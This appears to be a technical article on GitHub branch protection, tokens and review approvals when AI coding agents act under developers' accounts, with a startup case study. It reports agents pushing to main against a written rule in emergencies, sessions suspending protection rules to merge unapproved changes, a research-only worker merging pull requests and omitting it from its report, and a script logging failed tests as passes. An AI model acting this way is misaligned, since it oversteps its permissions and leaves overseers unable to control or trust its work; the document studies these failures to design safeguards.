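| Classic rule, default exemption | Writer or maintainer | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Classic rule, default exemption | Administrator or organization owner | Blocked | Very probably blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
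| Classic rule, no bypassing | Writer or maintainer | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Classic rule, no bypassing | Administrator or organization owner | Blocked | Very probably blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Organization ruleset, empty bypass list | Writer or maintainer | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Organization ruleset, empty bypass list | Administrator | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
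| Organization ruleset, empty bypass list | Organization owner | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |

For these five acts, a maintainer's account gives an agent no more power than a writer's account does. Under classic rules, the maintain role has an extra right to push to protected branches, but that right doesn't lift a rule's other requirements, and GitHub notes that it doesn't carry over to rulesets. A team worried about its agents can therefore leave its maintainers' roles unchanged and review its administrators first.

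The set-up matters most when an agent uses an administrator's account. With the default exemption, the agent can merge its own work that no one has read, and only the blocks on force pushes and deletion still apply. Ending the exemption blocks the merge, but the agent can edit the rule to restore it. An organization ruleset prevents this too, because repository administrators can't edit it. The administrator's agent then has no more power over `release` than a writer's agent.

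None of the three set-ups firmly restricts an organization owner's agent. The agent can edit the organization's ruleset, so every "Blocked" in the last row holds only until the agent changes the rules. An owner also has administrator powers in every repository of the organization, so a mistake by the owner's agent can spread much further than one by a repository administrator's agent. A company can set the rules a level higher only if its organization belongs to an enterprise account.

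Kaschimer's ruleset template for a typical project has one bypass entry, for organization administrators in pull-request mode. If a team copied it for the whole organization, an owner's agent could merge a pull request without an approval and without editing any rule. The entry is reasonable for owners who work by hand, but a team should delete it if any owner runs an agent under the same account.

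### Approvals that agents can give

Approving a colleague's change is the one act that GitHub allows in every row of the table. People with write access need this permission to review each other's code, so a team can't remove it without ending ordinary review.

Suppose two of the shop's developers each run an agent under their own account. The first developer's agent opens a pull request with the delivery charge. The second developer has told their agent to clear the day's review requests, and that agent approves it. GitHub records an approval from a second account with the write role, and the first agent merges. The merge needs no bypass, so it works even under an organization ruleset with an empty bypass list, though perhaps no person has read the change. Requiring a code owner's approval doesn't help if the second developer is a code owner. Requiring two approvals helps only if one of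 the reviewers keeps their agent away from their account.

An agent can also clear its developer's request for changes. When a person with admin permissions requests changes, GitHub blocks the merge until that person approves or someone dismisses the review. An approval from an agent on the same account counts as that person's approval. An agent that has fixed the problem the administrator raised might well treat approval as the natural next step.

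Sharing an account has one advantage here, because GitHub treats the developer and the agent as one person when it restricts what authors can approve. The developer can't approve a pull request that their agent opened, and the agent can't approve one that the developer opened. If the team requires someone other than the last pusher to approve the latest change, the developer also can't be the required reviewer for a push their agent made to a colleague's pull request. In each case, a third person has to approve. The rules fail only when the other reviewer's account also has an agent on it.

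A required review depends on accounts that the author of a change doesn't control. An administrator can quickly check the rules on a branch, but has no comparable way to see which colleagues let an agent submit reviews.

### A narrower token on the same account

The first step of the argument is incomplete because GitHub also takes the token's settings into account. An agent acting as the developer can therefore have fewer powers than the developer.

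*AI agent GitHub access without handing over your token* (Dodds, 2026) describes how agents usually get too many permissions. An engineer who wants a morning summary of open pull requests in four repositories creates a classic token, ticks the `repo` scope because that makes the error messages stop, and pastes the token into the chat. The agent can now push to every private repository the engineer can reach. Dodds compares this to letting the agent "be this engineer on GitHub". The job needs only a fine-grained token that can read pull requests and code in those four repositories. With that token, the agent could not perform any of the acts in the table, even if the engineer owned the organization.

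Dodds, writing on the blog of Kody, distinguishes who can read a token from what the token allows, which only GitHub enforces. Kody is a service that stores tokens and adds them to an agent's requests without showing them to the agent. This protects against token leaks but doesn't reduce what GitHub allows, so an agent that can't read an administrator's token can still use it to merge.

To push a branch and open a pull request, a coding agent needs write permission for the repository's contents and for pull requests. It doesn't need the separate "Administration" permission, and without that permission it can't edit the rules. According to GitHub's API reference, creating a repository ruleset requires write access to repository administration, and even listing all of an organization's rulesets requires write access to organization administration. A narrower token can therefore keep the agent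 from changing rules that the person can still change.

GitHub's documentation doesn't settle whether restricting an administrator's token also removes the administrator's default exemption from classic branch protection rules. Suppose the shop's administrator gives the agent a fine-grained token that can write code but not change settings, and the agent pushes an unapproved commit straight to `main`, where a classic rule keeps the default exemption. The push might succeed because GitHub gives the exemption to people with admin permissions to the repository, and the administrator still has them. It might fail because a token can do only what its permissions allow, and this one excludes administration.

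The most direct evidence comes from users. In *GitHub pushing to protected branches with fine grained token*, a Stack Overflow question, Th3S4mur41 wanted to automate releases that commit two files to a protected branch. In late 2022, a classic token from an administrator's account worked, but a fine-grained token from the same account with write permission for contents did not. Another user later answered that this permission was enough if "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" was off. In June 2023, Th3S4mur41 tried the fine-grained token again, found that it worked and supposed that GitHub had fixed the problem.

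If both users were right, the exemption comes from the account. The token had no permission to administer the repository, yet its push depended on an option that affects only accounts with a bypass. The evidence is thin because it comes from two users' reports, both three years old, and neither listed every rule on the branch.

A later report seems to suggest the opposite. In *Changes in permission-\*, handling since version 2.0.4*, andrej-urvantsev (2025) had a workflow that pushed to a protected branch with a GitHub App's token limited to reading metadata and writing contents. After an update to the tool that creates the token, GitHub refused the push. The push succeeded when andrej-urvantsev removed the limits, giving the token all of the app's permissions.

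The two results may be compatible, because an app's own token isn't tied to a person's account. GitHub says that whether a request with an installation token succeeds depends only on the app's permissions. If an app counts as an administrator only through its "Administration" permission, leaving that permission out of the token would end the exemption. A person's admin role belongs to their account, so creating a token with fewer permissions doesn't remove it. This explanation is a guess, and andrej-urvantsev didn't know whether the earlier successes or the later refusals were the mistake.

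A team does not need to settle the question if it assumes the worse answer and removes the exemption. The next table shows the combinations for an agent using an administrator's account.

| Classic rule | Agent's token | Push unapproved commits to the branch | Edit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default exemption | All the administrator's permissions | Allowed | Allowed |
| Default exemption | Contents and pull requests only | Probably allowed | Blocked |
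| No bypassing | All the administrator's permissions | Blocked until the agent edits the rule | Allowed |
| No bypassing | Contents and pull requests only | Blocked | Blocked |

The last combination is an exception to the four-step argument because the administrator can still open the settings page in a browser, confirm their identity and relax the rule, while the agent can't. It requires neither a second account nor an organization above the repository, so it also works for a developer alone with a personal project. That developer still can't easily push directly, because relaxing the rule relaxes it for the agent too.

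Narrowing a token's permissions can't separate everything an agent can do. An agent that can open pull requests can also approve a colleague's, because one GitHub permission covers both. GitHub also doesn't document a setting that would let a token push to ordinary branches but not use its owner's place on a ruleset's bypass list.

The agent must also be unable to reach the developer's other credentials. If an old `gh` login is still saved on the computer, an agent that is refused with its narrow token may find that login and use its broader permissions. An SSH key has no permission settings. It works only for Git operations, so the agent can't use it to approve a pull request or edit a rule, but pushes made with an administrator's key count as the administrator's.

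### Karakun's tests of instructions and hooks

GitHub may not be able to tell an agent from its developer, but the developer's computer often can. Coding tools can detect when they are running an agent's command, so a safeguard on the computer could block the agent's pushes but allow the developer's. Karakun's developer wanted this after the two incidents with Claude. They tried written instructions first and then a hook, a small program that Git runs at a set moment.

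The instructions were a short list of Git rules in a file that the agent reads when it starts work. One rule was to change the default branch only through a pull request. The agent pushed a routine change straight to `main` when it had no Git rules, but created a branch when it had the pull-request rule.

The developer then repeated the task, this time telling the agent that production was down, that a bad commit on `main` had broken the build and that the team was stuck until somebody fixed it. In two of seven runs, the agent pushed the fix straight to `main` despite the rule. Both fixes were correct, and the agent had verified them. It had read the rule and decided that an emergency justified an exception.

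The hook runs just before each push and cancels a push to `main` if it finds a marker set by a coding agent. Claude Code and Codex both set a marker in the environment of every command they run, and any program that command starts inherits it. The hook therefore also cancels a push to `main` made by a script the agent runs, which was how the first incident reached the main branches. The developer's own terminal has no marker, so their pushes go through.

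The hook also applies the `--force-if-includes` test to every force push, whichever options the agent chose. That would include a plain force push like the one Claude fell back on in the second incident.

In all six emergency runs with the hook in place, the agent put its fix on a separate branch and stopped to ask for approval. The developer then added an override variable to permit a single push. The agent could also have set this variable, so the developer ran the emergency 12 more times in three versions. In one version, nobody mentioned the override. In another, the instructions described it as something only the developer sets. The last version added that the developer was on a flight, couldn't be reached and gave the agent full authority. The agent never used the override, and `main` stayed unchanged in all 12 runs. In one run, the agent replied that the general permission didn't seem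 to cover "the one control designed to survive it".

These samples are small. If the hook made no difference and two of the 13 emergency runs were going to end in a direct push anyway, both would fall among the seven runs without the hook about 27% of the time. That comparison understates the case for the hook, however, because the hook automatically blocks any marked push. The runs with the hook test whether an agent will go around it, and none of the 18 ended with a change to `main`. If each run had the same chance of ending badly, 18 good results would still be compatible with a chance as high as about 15%, at the 95% confidence level. All the runs also come from one developer testing their own tool with one kind of emergency.

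Another of the developer's tests shows how easily a few runs can miss a real failure. The developer replayed the original task five times in throwaway repositories, with no rules. Each time, the agent wrote a script that was safe to load and checked its output before committing, so the developer dropped two rules about unsafe scripts and unchecked output. But both mistakes had happened before, and an error that occurs once in 20 attempts has a 77% chance of not appearing in five.

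The runs with the hook also had a drawback that the developer doesn't discuss. In the version with the flight, production stayed broken because the agent wouldn't use the override. That is the right outcome for a personal project. A shop losing sales might prefer the correct fix that the agent pushed in two of the first seven runs, and it would need a colleague who can approve the fix while the developer is away.

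### Why local safeguards remain conventions

Instruction files, command filters and Git hooks can reduce accidents, but each depends on the agent's cooperation or on the route a change takes to the server. A command filter, which both Claude Code and Codex support, reads a command before it runs and can refuse it. The first two columns of results below are based on the Karakun developer's comparison, and the last is inferred from how the tools work.

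| Safeguard | Agent pushes to `main` itself | A script that the agent runs pushes to `main` | Agent merges a pull request through `gh` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch rule with no bypass for the account | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses if an approval is missing |
| Git hook that recognises agents | Refuses | Refuses | Does not run |
| Command filter | Refuses | Misses it | Refuses if the filter covers that command |
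| Instruction file | Worked in 5 of 7 emergency runs | Worked in 5 of 7 emergency runs | Not tested |

An instruction file only adds text to the model's context and can't block an action, which is why an urgent request could outweigh it in two runs. Making the file longer wouldn't fix this. The developer kept the list short because every line takes up space in the agent's context and a short rule leaves less room for reading an exception into it.

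A command filter can block commands, but it checks only their text. It can detect an explicit push but not one made inside a Python script, because the command text shows only that a script is being run. Filters are still useful for blocking a few plainly dangerous commands.

The Git hook catches the script but has gaps. Git runs it for every push made with the `git` command, unless someone uses the option to skip hooks or points Git to a different hooks folder. A program that pushes through a Git library never runs the hook. The agent could also remove the marker, and the hook would then treat its push as the developer's. The developer accepts these limits, reasoning that an agent would have to evade the hook deliberately, whereas pushing a fix in an emergency is a judgement call. The hook therefore helps against a well-meaning agent that makes hasty decisions. It helps much less when an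 outsider has hidden instructions in a web page or an issue that the agent reads, because those instructions can tell the agent to evade the hook.

The hook also covers only pushes. Merging a pull request through `gh`, approving one and editing a rule all go straight to GitHub, so Git never runs the hook. This matters most on an administrator's account with the default exemption. GitHub already blocks force pushes there, and the hook adds a block on direct pushes to `main`, but the agent can still open a pull request and immediately merge it without an approval. The developer's written rules tell the agent to ask before merging, so that part of the protection again depends on the agent following the instruction file.

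Cloning a repository doesn't copy its Git hooks, so a second laptop, a colleague's clone or an agent running in the cloud has no hook until somebody installs one there. Karakun's developer says of the hook that "this protects my machine, not my repository". Teams can commit instruction files and command filters to the repository so that every clone includes them, but they affect only agent tools that read them. None of the three safeguards applies if a thief copies the developer's token to another machine and uses it there. On the developer's own computer, the agent normally runs as the same user who owns the hook and the instruction file, so it can edit both.

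Local measures are reliable when the operating system enforces them and the agent can't change them. A sandbox such as Claude Code's can hide the developer's credentials from the agent, if the developer configures it to do so and exempts no commands. An agent that can't reach the developer's credential can't act as the developer, so the second step of the argument no longer holds. To publish its work, the agent then needs its own credential, which can be a narrower token on the same account or a key to a separate account.

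## A company whose agents used an administrator's account

Bashi AI, the London startup where Manji is technical lead, builds a platform that reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for lending funds. Three people, Manji and two software engineers, work on the code. Their agents had no credentials of their own and used the account of whoever ran them. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at the same time, all under his GitHub account, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and edit the protection rules.

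Manji's October 2026 study covers the 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July, when it created the repository, and 16 October. Researchers usually study agents' pull requests from outside, in public repositories. Manji also had the transcripts of his own agents' sessions, so he could compare GitHub's record of an approval with what had happened on his computer.

An orchestrator session kept the list of current tasks, wrote instructions for other sessions and ran the merges. A project-management session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. Other sessions each built one feature or did one data task, and any session could start short-lived workers for a single step.

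### What the company promised its auditor

Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit because prospective clients had asked how it protected their confidential documents. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) explains that a SOC 2 report helps a service company's customers judge whether its internal controls address the risks to the service. The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

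One of them, CC8.1, covers changes to software and other systems. Under this criterion, a company should authorize, test, approve and implement changes in a way that meets its objectives. The AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) lists "points of focus" under each criterion. Those for CC8.1 include a process for approving changes before implementation and one for emergency changes.

Neither CC8.1 nor its points of focus require a second person to approve a change, and EY notes that a company doesn't have to meet every point of focus. GitLab's *Own your controls and evidence* argues that many approval procedures teams consider compulsory are only audit conventions. Bashi AI therefore had to choose its own control. It required every change to `main` and every release to `production` to go through a pull request that had passed a check named `test` and that an account other than the author's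 had approved. It deliberately left merges between working branches outside the control.

Having made that choice, the company needed its approvals to be good evidence. An auditor who sees an approval from a second account will normally assume that a second person accepted the change.

### Matching GitHub's records to the agents' transcripts

Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the developer's computer and deletes it after about 30 days. Manji's transcripts therefore went back only to 14 September, but there were still more than 2,000 files. He searched them for every way a session could approve or merge a pull request, including the team's own scripts. He then matched each command to the GitHub event that followed it. The event had to come within ten minutes of a direct command, or within four hours for a script that waited for tests.

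To test the method, he checked 15 approvals and 15 merges by hand. The method was right about all 15 approvals and 14 of the merges. He had credited the other merge to a command that had stopped early, when a later command from an agent had made it. The samples are small, and a method that got 18% of its matches wrong would still get 15 out of 15 right about one time in 20.

Working out which pull requests agents had prepared was harder, because the team labelled them inconsistently. Of the 786, 229 carried an explicit sign of an agent, such as a co-author line. Another 428 came from the lead account without such a sign, and Manji assumed that agents had opened those too. He could check 342 of them against transcripts, and an agent session had opened 330 of those. Agents therefore probably had a part in 657 pull requests, or 84%. A bot that updates dependencies opened 63 of the rest. The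 last 66 came from the engineers' accounts without a label, but the engineers also used agents, so agents may have written some of those too.

From 28 September, when the team began working under its review rule, the lead account approved 86 pull requests, not counting the bot's, and an agent session submitted every approval. Most came from a script that approved a pull request only if all the tests on its head commit had passed. The project-management session reviewed the code beforehand, but the transcripts don't show whether Manji read it.

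The lead account also made 317 of the 332 merges in that period. For 262 of these, a session had issued the merge or run one of the team's merge scripts. For another 24, a session had turned on GitHub's automatic merging, which merges a pull request once it meets the rules. Agents' one-off scripts account for 24 more. Manji found no command for the remaining seven.

### The merge test

Manji then applied his merge test to every merge. A merge passes if, when it happened, the pull request's head commit had a standing approval from another account and the latest run of `test` on that commit had succeeded.

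The test uses the pull request's head commit because Bashi AI squash-merges its pull requests into `main`. Squashing combines a pull request's commits into one new commit, so reviews and checks from before the merge can't refer to it.

The condition on `test` accounts for repeated runs. Suppose the online shop's `test` check passes on commit Q at 10:45 but fails when someone reruns it at 10:50, and an agent merges at 10:55. The merge fails the condition despite the earlier pass. Now suppose the check passes at 10:45, the agent merges at 10:50, and someone reruns the check at 11:00. GitHub's API returns only the latest run by default, so a script relying on that default would find no run from before the merge and wrongly report the change as untested. Manji therefore fetched every run.

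Every merge to a protected branch should pass the test if the branch's rules were in force, because GitHub has already enforced both conditions. Repeating the test afterwards finds merges that GitHub's enforcement missed because somebody had switched it off, the branch had no protection, or a tool had misreported a result. The test needs only read access to the repository and about a thousand requests for 786 pull requests, so a team could run it every night.

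### Results by period

The table leaves out the dependency bot's pull requests.

| Period | Merges | Approved by another account on the head commit | Check passed on the head commit | Passed the merge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |
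| Enforced, from 3 October, `main` only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |

During the setup period, the rule on `main` kept GitHub's default exemption for administrators, and only about a quarter of merges passed. Few failed because of tests. In 264 cases no other account had approved anything before the merge, and in 22 more the approval was for an earlier commit. These merges did not violate the company's control, which it had not yet adopted, but they show that a required review achieves little when the account that does most of the merging is exempt from it.

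Once enforcement stayed on for administrators, every merge into `main` passed. This is good evidence that the option to bind administrators works, even against dozens of agents on an administrator's account. But GitHub still let the lead account edit the rule on any day in October. The transcripts show that no session suspended the approval or test requirement after 3 October. Manji doesn't explain why the sessions stopped doing this, and two weeks is a short time to judge from.

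The company merged 45 pull requests a week in the setup period and 129 a week afterwards, while the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from one hour to nearly 22. Manji declines to attribute the longer merge time to the review requirement, because in the same weeks the team also changed its tests, began merging pull requests one at a time and worked through a large backlog.

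### Switching the rule off and on again

The failures in late September happened because the lead account could edit the rule. On 25 September at 12:59 UTC, an agent session extended the review rule to administrators. About an hour later, a different session removed that setting. That session and its workers merged nine pull requests as administrators, then restored the setting at 16:19. None of the ten pull requests the team merged that day had an approval.

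On 29 September, a script lowered the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the number ten seconds later. From 30 September, the team was dealing with a security problem, for which it had recorded an emergency change. During that work, agents' scripts lifted the rule for administrators just before each merge and restored it straight afterwards.

Together, these changes explain every unapproved merge into a protected branch during the transition. Of the 18 merges that failed the test, 16 went into `main`, one was a release into `production` and one went into an unprotected working branch. Thirteen of the 17 merges into protected branches received approval afterwards and four never did.

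Agents made every protection change that Manji found in the transcripts, but he doesn't present this as agents defying the company. He calls the 17 merges violations made under deliberate exceptions. The transcripts would not include any changes that a person made on GitHub's website. He is worried because the same credential let a session approve a change and suspend the rule requiring that approval.

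GitHub's settings page shows only the current settings, so someone who opened it a minute after one of these merges would have seen the rule in force. Bashi AI's plan did not include API access to the organization's audit log, so Manji reconstructed the history from the transcripts and the team's change log. The merge test finds such merges without a log, because restoring the rule does not add the missing approval. The test can't show why the merges happened, and transcripts that show the reason disappear within a month.

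Written instructions did not prevent such actions either. On 19 August, a worker instructed to do research, report back and take no action merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team learned of it from a routine query, because the worker's report did not mention it. Between 21 September and 8 October, the team wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents. Technical mechanisms enforced three of them and partly enforced seven. The other 35 worked only if a later session read and followed them. Similarly, in Karakun's experiment, an agent twice set aside a written rule during an emergency.

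### Four merges that a script wrongly recorded as passing

On 1 October, the rule had been lifted for administrators, so only the agents' own merge script still checked the tests. After a test job failed and somebody ran it again, the script checked a summary status for the whole pull request instead of the result of `test` on the head commit. It treated the tests as passed and merged four pull requests. Three of them had a run of `test` that had completed and failed, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge.

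The code may well have been fine, since the failing test depended on the date and was also failing on `main` that day. But the change log recorded all four merges as having passed, which would have misled an auditor relying on it. The merge test identified all four from GitHub's own records.

The team corrected the script so that it reads the named check on the head commit, and told its agents never to record a merge as passing without that query. The rule on `main` gives stronger protection because GitHub looks up the required check itself and ignores any script's summary. While the rule was enforced, GitHub would have refused the merge despite the same bug.

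### Seven merges in 58 seconds

Agents often split a large change into a stack of pull requests, which lets reviewers read it in pieces. Each pull request targets the branch of the one below it, and only the bottom one targets `main`.

On 14 October, one engineer approved a stack of eight pull requests in which agents had redesigned the front end of the website. The engineer approved all eight between 17:05 and 17:15, with a written review of several hundred characters on each. The orchestrator session planned to merge the upper seven into the bottom one, which would then get a final review. It started from the top at 17:16 and finished all seven merges in 58 seconds.

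Each of these merges added a merge commit to the branch underneath, so the next pull request had a new head commit. Its approval was still for the old head, and `test` had not yet run on the new one, but the orchestrator merged it anyway. Six of the seven therefore failed the merge test. The tests on those six started about 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all of them passed.

GitHub blocked none of this because the company had protected only `main` and `production`. The bottom pull request targeted `main`, and folding the others into it had changed its head commit, so GitHub dismissed the engineer's earlier approval. The engineer approved the new version at 17:51, the test passed at 18:06, and the combined change of 1,325 lines in 56 files reached `main` seconds later.

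The six merges did not violate the company's own control. Manji considers it reasonable to combine a stack on working branches and check only the result, and the protection on `main` worked as intended. Still, the repository's history shows the technical lead merging seven pull requests in under a minute, six of them on outdated approvals. It also can't show whether the engineer reread 1,325 lines before the last approval or relied on the eight reviews from less than an hour before. A person could run a loop just as fast, but at Bashi AI such loops were an ordinary part of the agents' work.

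### An account's approval and a person's decision

All 263 merges into `main` from 3 October had a valid approval from a second account, but the approvals came from different sources.

| Who opened the pull request | Whose approval it rested on | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| Lead account, through an agent | An engineer's account | 185 |
| An engineer's account | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| An engineer's account, with signs of an agent | Lead account, through an agent session | 57 |
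| An engineer's account, without such signs | Lead account, through an agent session | 14 |

The 185 merges in the first row show the one advantage of a shared account. Manji's account could not approve pull requests his agents had opened, so an engineer's account had to. But when an engineer opened a pull request, any session on Manji's account could supply the second approval. That was the only valid approval in 71 merges (27%). In 57 of those, an agent had also helped build the change, so the two people on record may both have been agents.

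Sometimes Manji made the decision himself and a session passed it on. At other times he left the decision to a session that he had told to review the change critically. Both produce the same approval on GitHub, and he kept no record of which approvals were his own decisions. He says the 71 approvals don't show that 71 decisions were missing, only that nobody can now establish who made them. GitLab makes the general point that a team can't reconstruct what it never recorded.

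Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, found the same gap in public repositories and concluded that the logs identify who executed a merge but not who decided on it. They classified 29,585 agent-related pull requests, mostly from mid-2025, by who started each one and which account merged it. Automation accounts carried out only 54 merges. In 33 of those, a person had already reviewed the change, so the bot was only carrying out a decision. The other 21 had no recorded review, and the logs don't show whether people had set up automatic merging or an agent had acted alone.

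Chung and Hassan's main finding, that people keep almost all the authority to merge, looks weaker in light of Bashi AI. They counted an account as an agent's if GitHub marked it as a bot or if its login contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude", so an agent merging through a developer's account would count as that developer. The lead account's 317 merges at Bashi AI would presumably all have counted as human. Chung and Hassan treat the 21 unreviewed merges, 0.07% of their sample, as an upper bound on merges that agents decided alone, but that bound holds only if agents never merged through people's accounts, and we can't tell from their data how often that happened.

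Agents were also involved in the 192 merges that relied on an engineer's approval. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then reads their findings and the draft, and decides whether to post it. The engineers gave 3 and 4 out of 5 to the statement that they had read and understood every changed line, and 2 and 3 for knowing whether a person or an agent had prepared a colleague's pull request.

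That engineer's practice is still better evidence than the lead account's approvals, because a person accepts or rejects the change. But, as Manji points out, a person who checks an agent's findings may not notice what the agent missed. A team can also decide openly that some changes don't need a person's approval. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes Claude Approvals, a later Anthropic feature that approves changes under a policy the team writes and stores in the repository. The written policy shows whether an agent had permission to approve.

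### What the auditor would see

Manji expects an auditor to examine the changes that reached `production`. The five releases by 16 October carried 43 of the 71 changes whose only approval came from an agent session. He thinks the auditor would read those approvals as the technical lead's own. The six stack merges would not come up, since they happened on working branches.

He proposes that the company tell the auditor that agents submitted some of the approvals, and support those approvals with a record showing that a person with authority was responsible for each decision. This seems right. CC8.1 lets the company choose how it approves changes, so letting an agent approve some of them isn't obviously a breach. But presenting an agent's approval as a second person's would be misleading, however the auditor judged the control.

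The lead account let one person approve changes, merge them and change the rules, which auditors call a risk of management override. Bashi AI would have had this weakness even without agents, but its agents used the account all day.

The merges made with the rule lifted raise the question of whether approval can come afterwards. The *Trust Services Criteria* normally call for approval before implementation. For emergencies, they call for a process for authorizing, testing and approving urgent changes, but they don't specify when approval must happen. Approving an urgent fix soon afterwards could therefore be acceptable, and Manji expects an auditor to treat it differently from never approving it. The four merges that nobody ever approved would be much harder to defend. The merge on 29 September is also awkward, because the company didn't record the emergency until the next day.

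All of this is Manji's forecast of an audit that has not happened. No auditor has looked at the evidence.

### How much weight the study can bear

The study covers one repository and three developers at one company, Bashi AI, and full enforcement lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held the administrator account, chose which incidents to record and manages the two engineers he surveyed. Claude, the model behind the agents he was studying, helped him analyse the data and write the paper. Manji says he checked every figure against the data, but suggests that having an engineer re-run the merge test would be a stronger check. He cannot release the transcripts because of client confidentiality, but plans to publish the scripts and summary tables.

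The merge test results come directly from GitHub's records, and anyone with access to the repository could reproduce them. The finding that agents submitted all of the lead account's approvals depends on matching commands to events, but there were no exceptions in 86 pull requests, so a few wrong matches would not change the overall pattern. The explanations are less certain because they rely on transcripts that omit anything done on GitHub's website and on a change log that agents helped to write. That log wrongly lists four merges as having passed their tests.

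Probably more than 71 merges relied on an approval that an agent had submitted. Manji had transcripts only from his own computer, so he could not check whether agents had submitted any of the engineers' approvals.

Bashi AI is not typical, since few teams run so many agents through one account. Most of the incidents also required that account to have administrator rights. A team whose agents use accounts with only write access could still end up with approvals like the 71, but its agents could not switch the rule off.

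### The remedies and which ones Bashi AI has tried

Manji ends with a checklist of eight measures. The company had only one of them in place during the study, and most of the others are untested proposals.

| Measure | What it would have changed | Status at Bashi AI |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agent identities, approval by a code owner who is a person, protection settings for people only | The 71 approvals and the suspended rules | Untried |
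| Approval of the latest push by someone other than the person who pushed | Possibly some of the 71, where the lead account had also pushed last | Untried |
| A session's identifier in every review and merge message | Tracing an approval to a session | Untried |
| A decision about which branches need evidence, with rules on those branches | The seven stack merges | Untried |
| Merge tools that read the named check on the head commit | The four false passes | In place |
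| The merge test on a schedule, with results for each branch | Finding unapproved merges within a day | Run once, for the study |
| A log of every protection change, with who made it and why | Explaining the suspended rules later | Untried |
| Regular questions to reviewers about what they read | Knowing what an approval means | Asked once, for the study |

The first measure would stop an agent's approval from counting and put the rules out of the agent's reach. The scheduled merge test and the log would only reveal a problem afterwards, but they are the easiest to start with because they need no change to how the agents work. A session's identifier is weaker evidence than it looks because an agent writes it, so Manji accepts it only when the platform ties it to an identity that belongs to that agent.

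He applies the same reasoning to records of decisions. If an agent can write "approved by the technical lead" in a log, the entry isn't evidence that the lead approved anything. A record is good evidence only if it arrives through a channel that no agent can use, such as an approval from an account whose credentials only a person holds. So the company needs both a separate identity for the agents and an account that they can't use. If it made only the first change, the lead account's approvals would be as ambiguous as before.

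Three days after the study's cutoff, agents at Bashi AI were still using the lead account, the working branches were still unprotected, and the option concerning the latest push was still off. The team had prepared its tests to run in a merge queue but had not switched the queue on. Manji planned to apply the first four measures before the auditor tested the company's controls.

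## Giving agents their own accounts and limiting them

An agent can act under its own identity through a machine account, an app or the token that GitHub creates for each workflow job. The choice affects what the server records, how long a stolen credential works and whether a protection rule can name the agent.

### Machine accounts, apps and workflow tokens

A machine account is an ordinary user account that only a program uses. Someone signs up for it, gives it a role in the repository and creates a token or SSH key for it. The server records its name as it would a person's, and the account takes up a seat in the organization. The main drawback is that roles are coarse, since the lowest standard role that can push code, the write role, also lets the account merge and approve pull requests and edit workflows. GitHub's *About apps*, written for a now-discontinued version of its server software,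 advises developers not to set up a shared personal account as a bot.

A GitHub App has separate permissions for separate tasks instead of a role. In GitHub's example, a program only needs to read a repository. An OAuth app would have to request a scope that also allows editing the code and settings, whereas a GitHub App can request read access alone. A GitHub App doesn't use a seat, and it stays installed when the person who set it up leaves. GitHub recommends GitHub Apps for long-lived integrations and work in an organization, and personal access tokens for testing and short-lived scripts.

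An app's installation token expires after an hour, but the private key used to create the tokens works until someone revokes it. An agent that can read the key can keep creating new tokens, so a separate program should hold the key and give the agent only the current token.

The workflow token needs no set-up. GitHub records its actions under the name of the `github-actions` bot, whichever workflow used it. If a team runs an agent, a release script and a labelling script as workflows, the actions of all three appear under the same name.

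| Identity | Name the server records | Lifetime | Can a rule name it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine account | The account's, like a person's | Up to a year or no end date for a fine-grained token; long for an SSH key | Yes, on push allow-lists and a repository ruleset's bypass list |
| App | The app's | One hour for a token; until somebody revokes it for the private key | Yes, on push allow-lists and bypass lists |
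| Workflow token | `github-actions`, for every workflow | Until the job ends | As the required source of a status check, but not on a push allow-list |

### A workflow that could approve but not merge

*Why Dependabot auto-merge fails on protected branches (and how to fix it)* (Claerhout, 2026) describes a workflow that runs into the last limit in the table. When Dependabot opens a pull request for a small version update, the workflow uses the workflow token to approve it and turn on auto-merge, so that GitHub merges it once the branch's rules allow. The branch has a classic rule that restricts pushes to a few listed people.

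The approval succeeds, but turning on auto-merge fails with a message that the user is not authorized for the protected branch. The push restriction applies to auto-merge because GitHub merges on behalf of whoever enabled it, and a merge is a push to the branch. The restriction doesn't affect approvals.

Users can't solve this by adding GitHub Actions through the list's search, because the search finds only apps installed on the repository or organization, and nobody can install GitHub's own Actions app.

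Claerhout considers three solutions. Dropping the restriction would let everyone with the write role push, subject to the other rules. A personal access token from someone allowed to push would work but tie the automation to that person. He recommends registering an app that can write code and pull requests, installing it on the repository and adding it to the list of those allowed to push. The workflow uses the app's token only to turn on auto-merge and still approves with its own token, so the approval and the merge appear under different names.

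That arrangement satisfies a required review without a person reading the update. A team might reasonably accept this for small updates from a bot it knows. For a coding agent's work, the recorded approval would be much weaker than it looks, because one workflow file controls both identities. Each new identity that can submit reviews is another possible source of approval, so a team that adds identities also has to decide whose approvals count.

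Another reason to prefer an app, which Claerhout mentions, is that events caused with the workflow token do not start other workflows. If an agent opened a pull request with that token, the required `test` check might never run, and the pull request could not merge. Events caused with an app's token start workflows normally.

### A team of five

Suppose five people now work on the online shop, one organization owner and four developers with the write role. They want an agent that can write code and open pull requests in the shop's repository but cannot touch anything else. They could set it up as follows:

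1. The owner registers a private app, which nobody can install outside the organization, and installs it on the shop's repository only. The app can write code and pull requests. It has no permission to change repository settings, workflow files or check results, and none over the organization.
2. The agent runs on a machine that holds no developer's credentials. A program elsewhere keeps the app's private key and sends the agent a new token when the old one expires.
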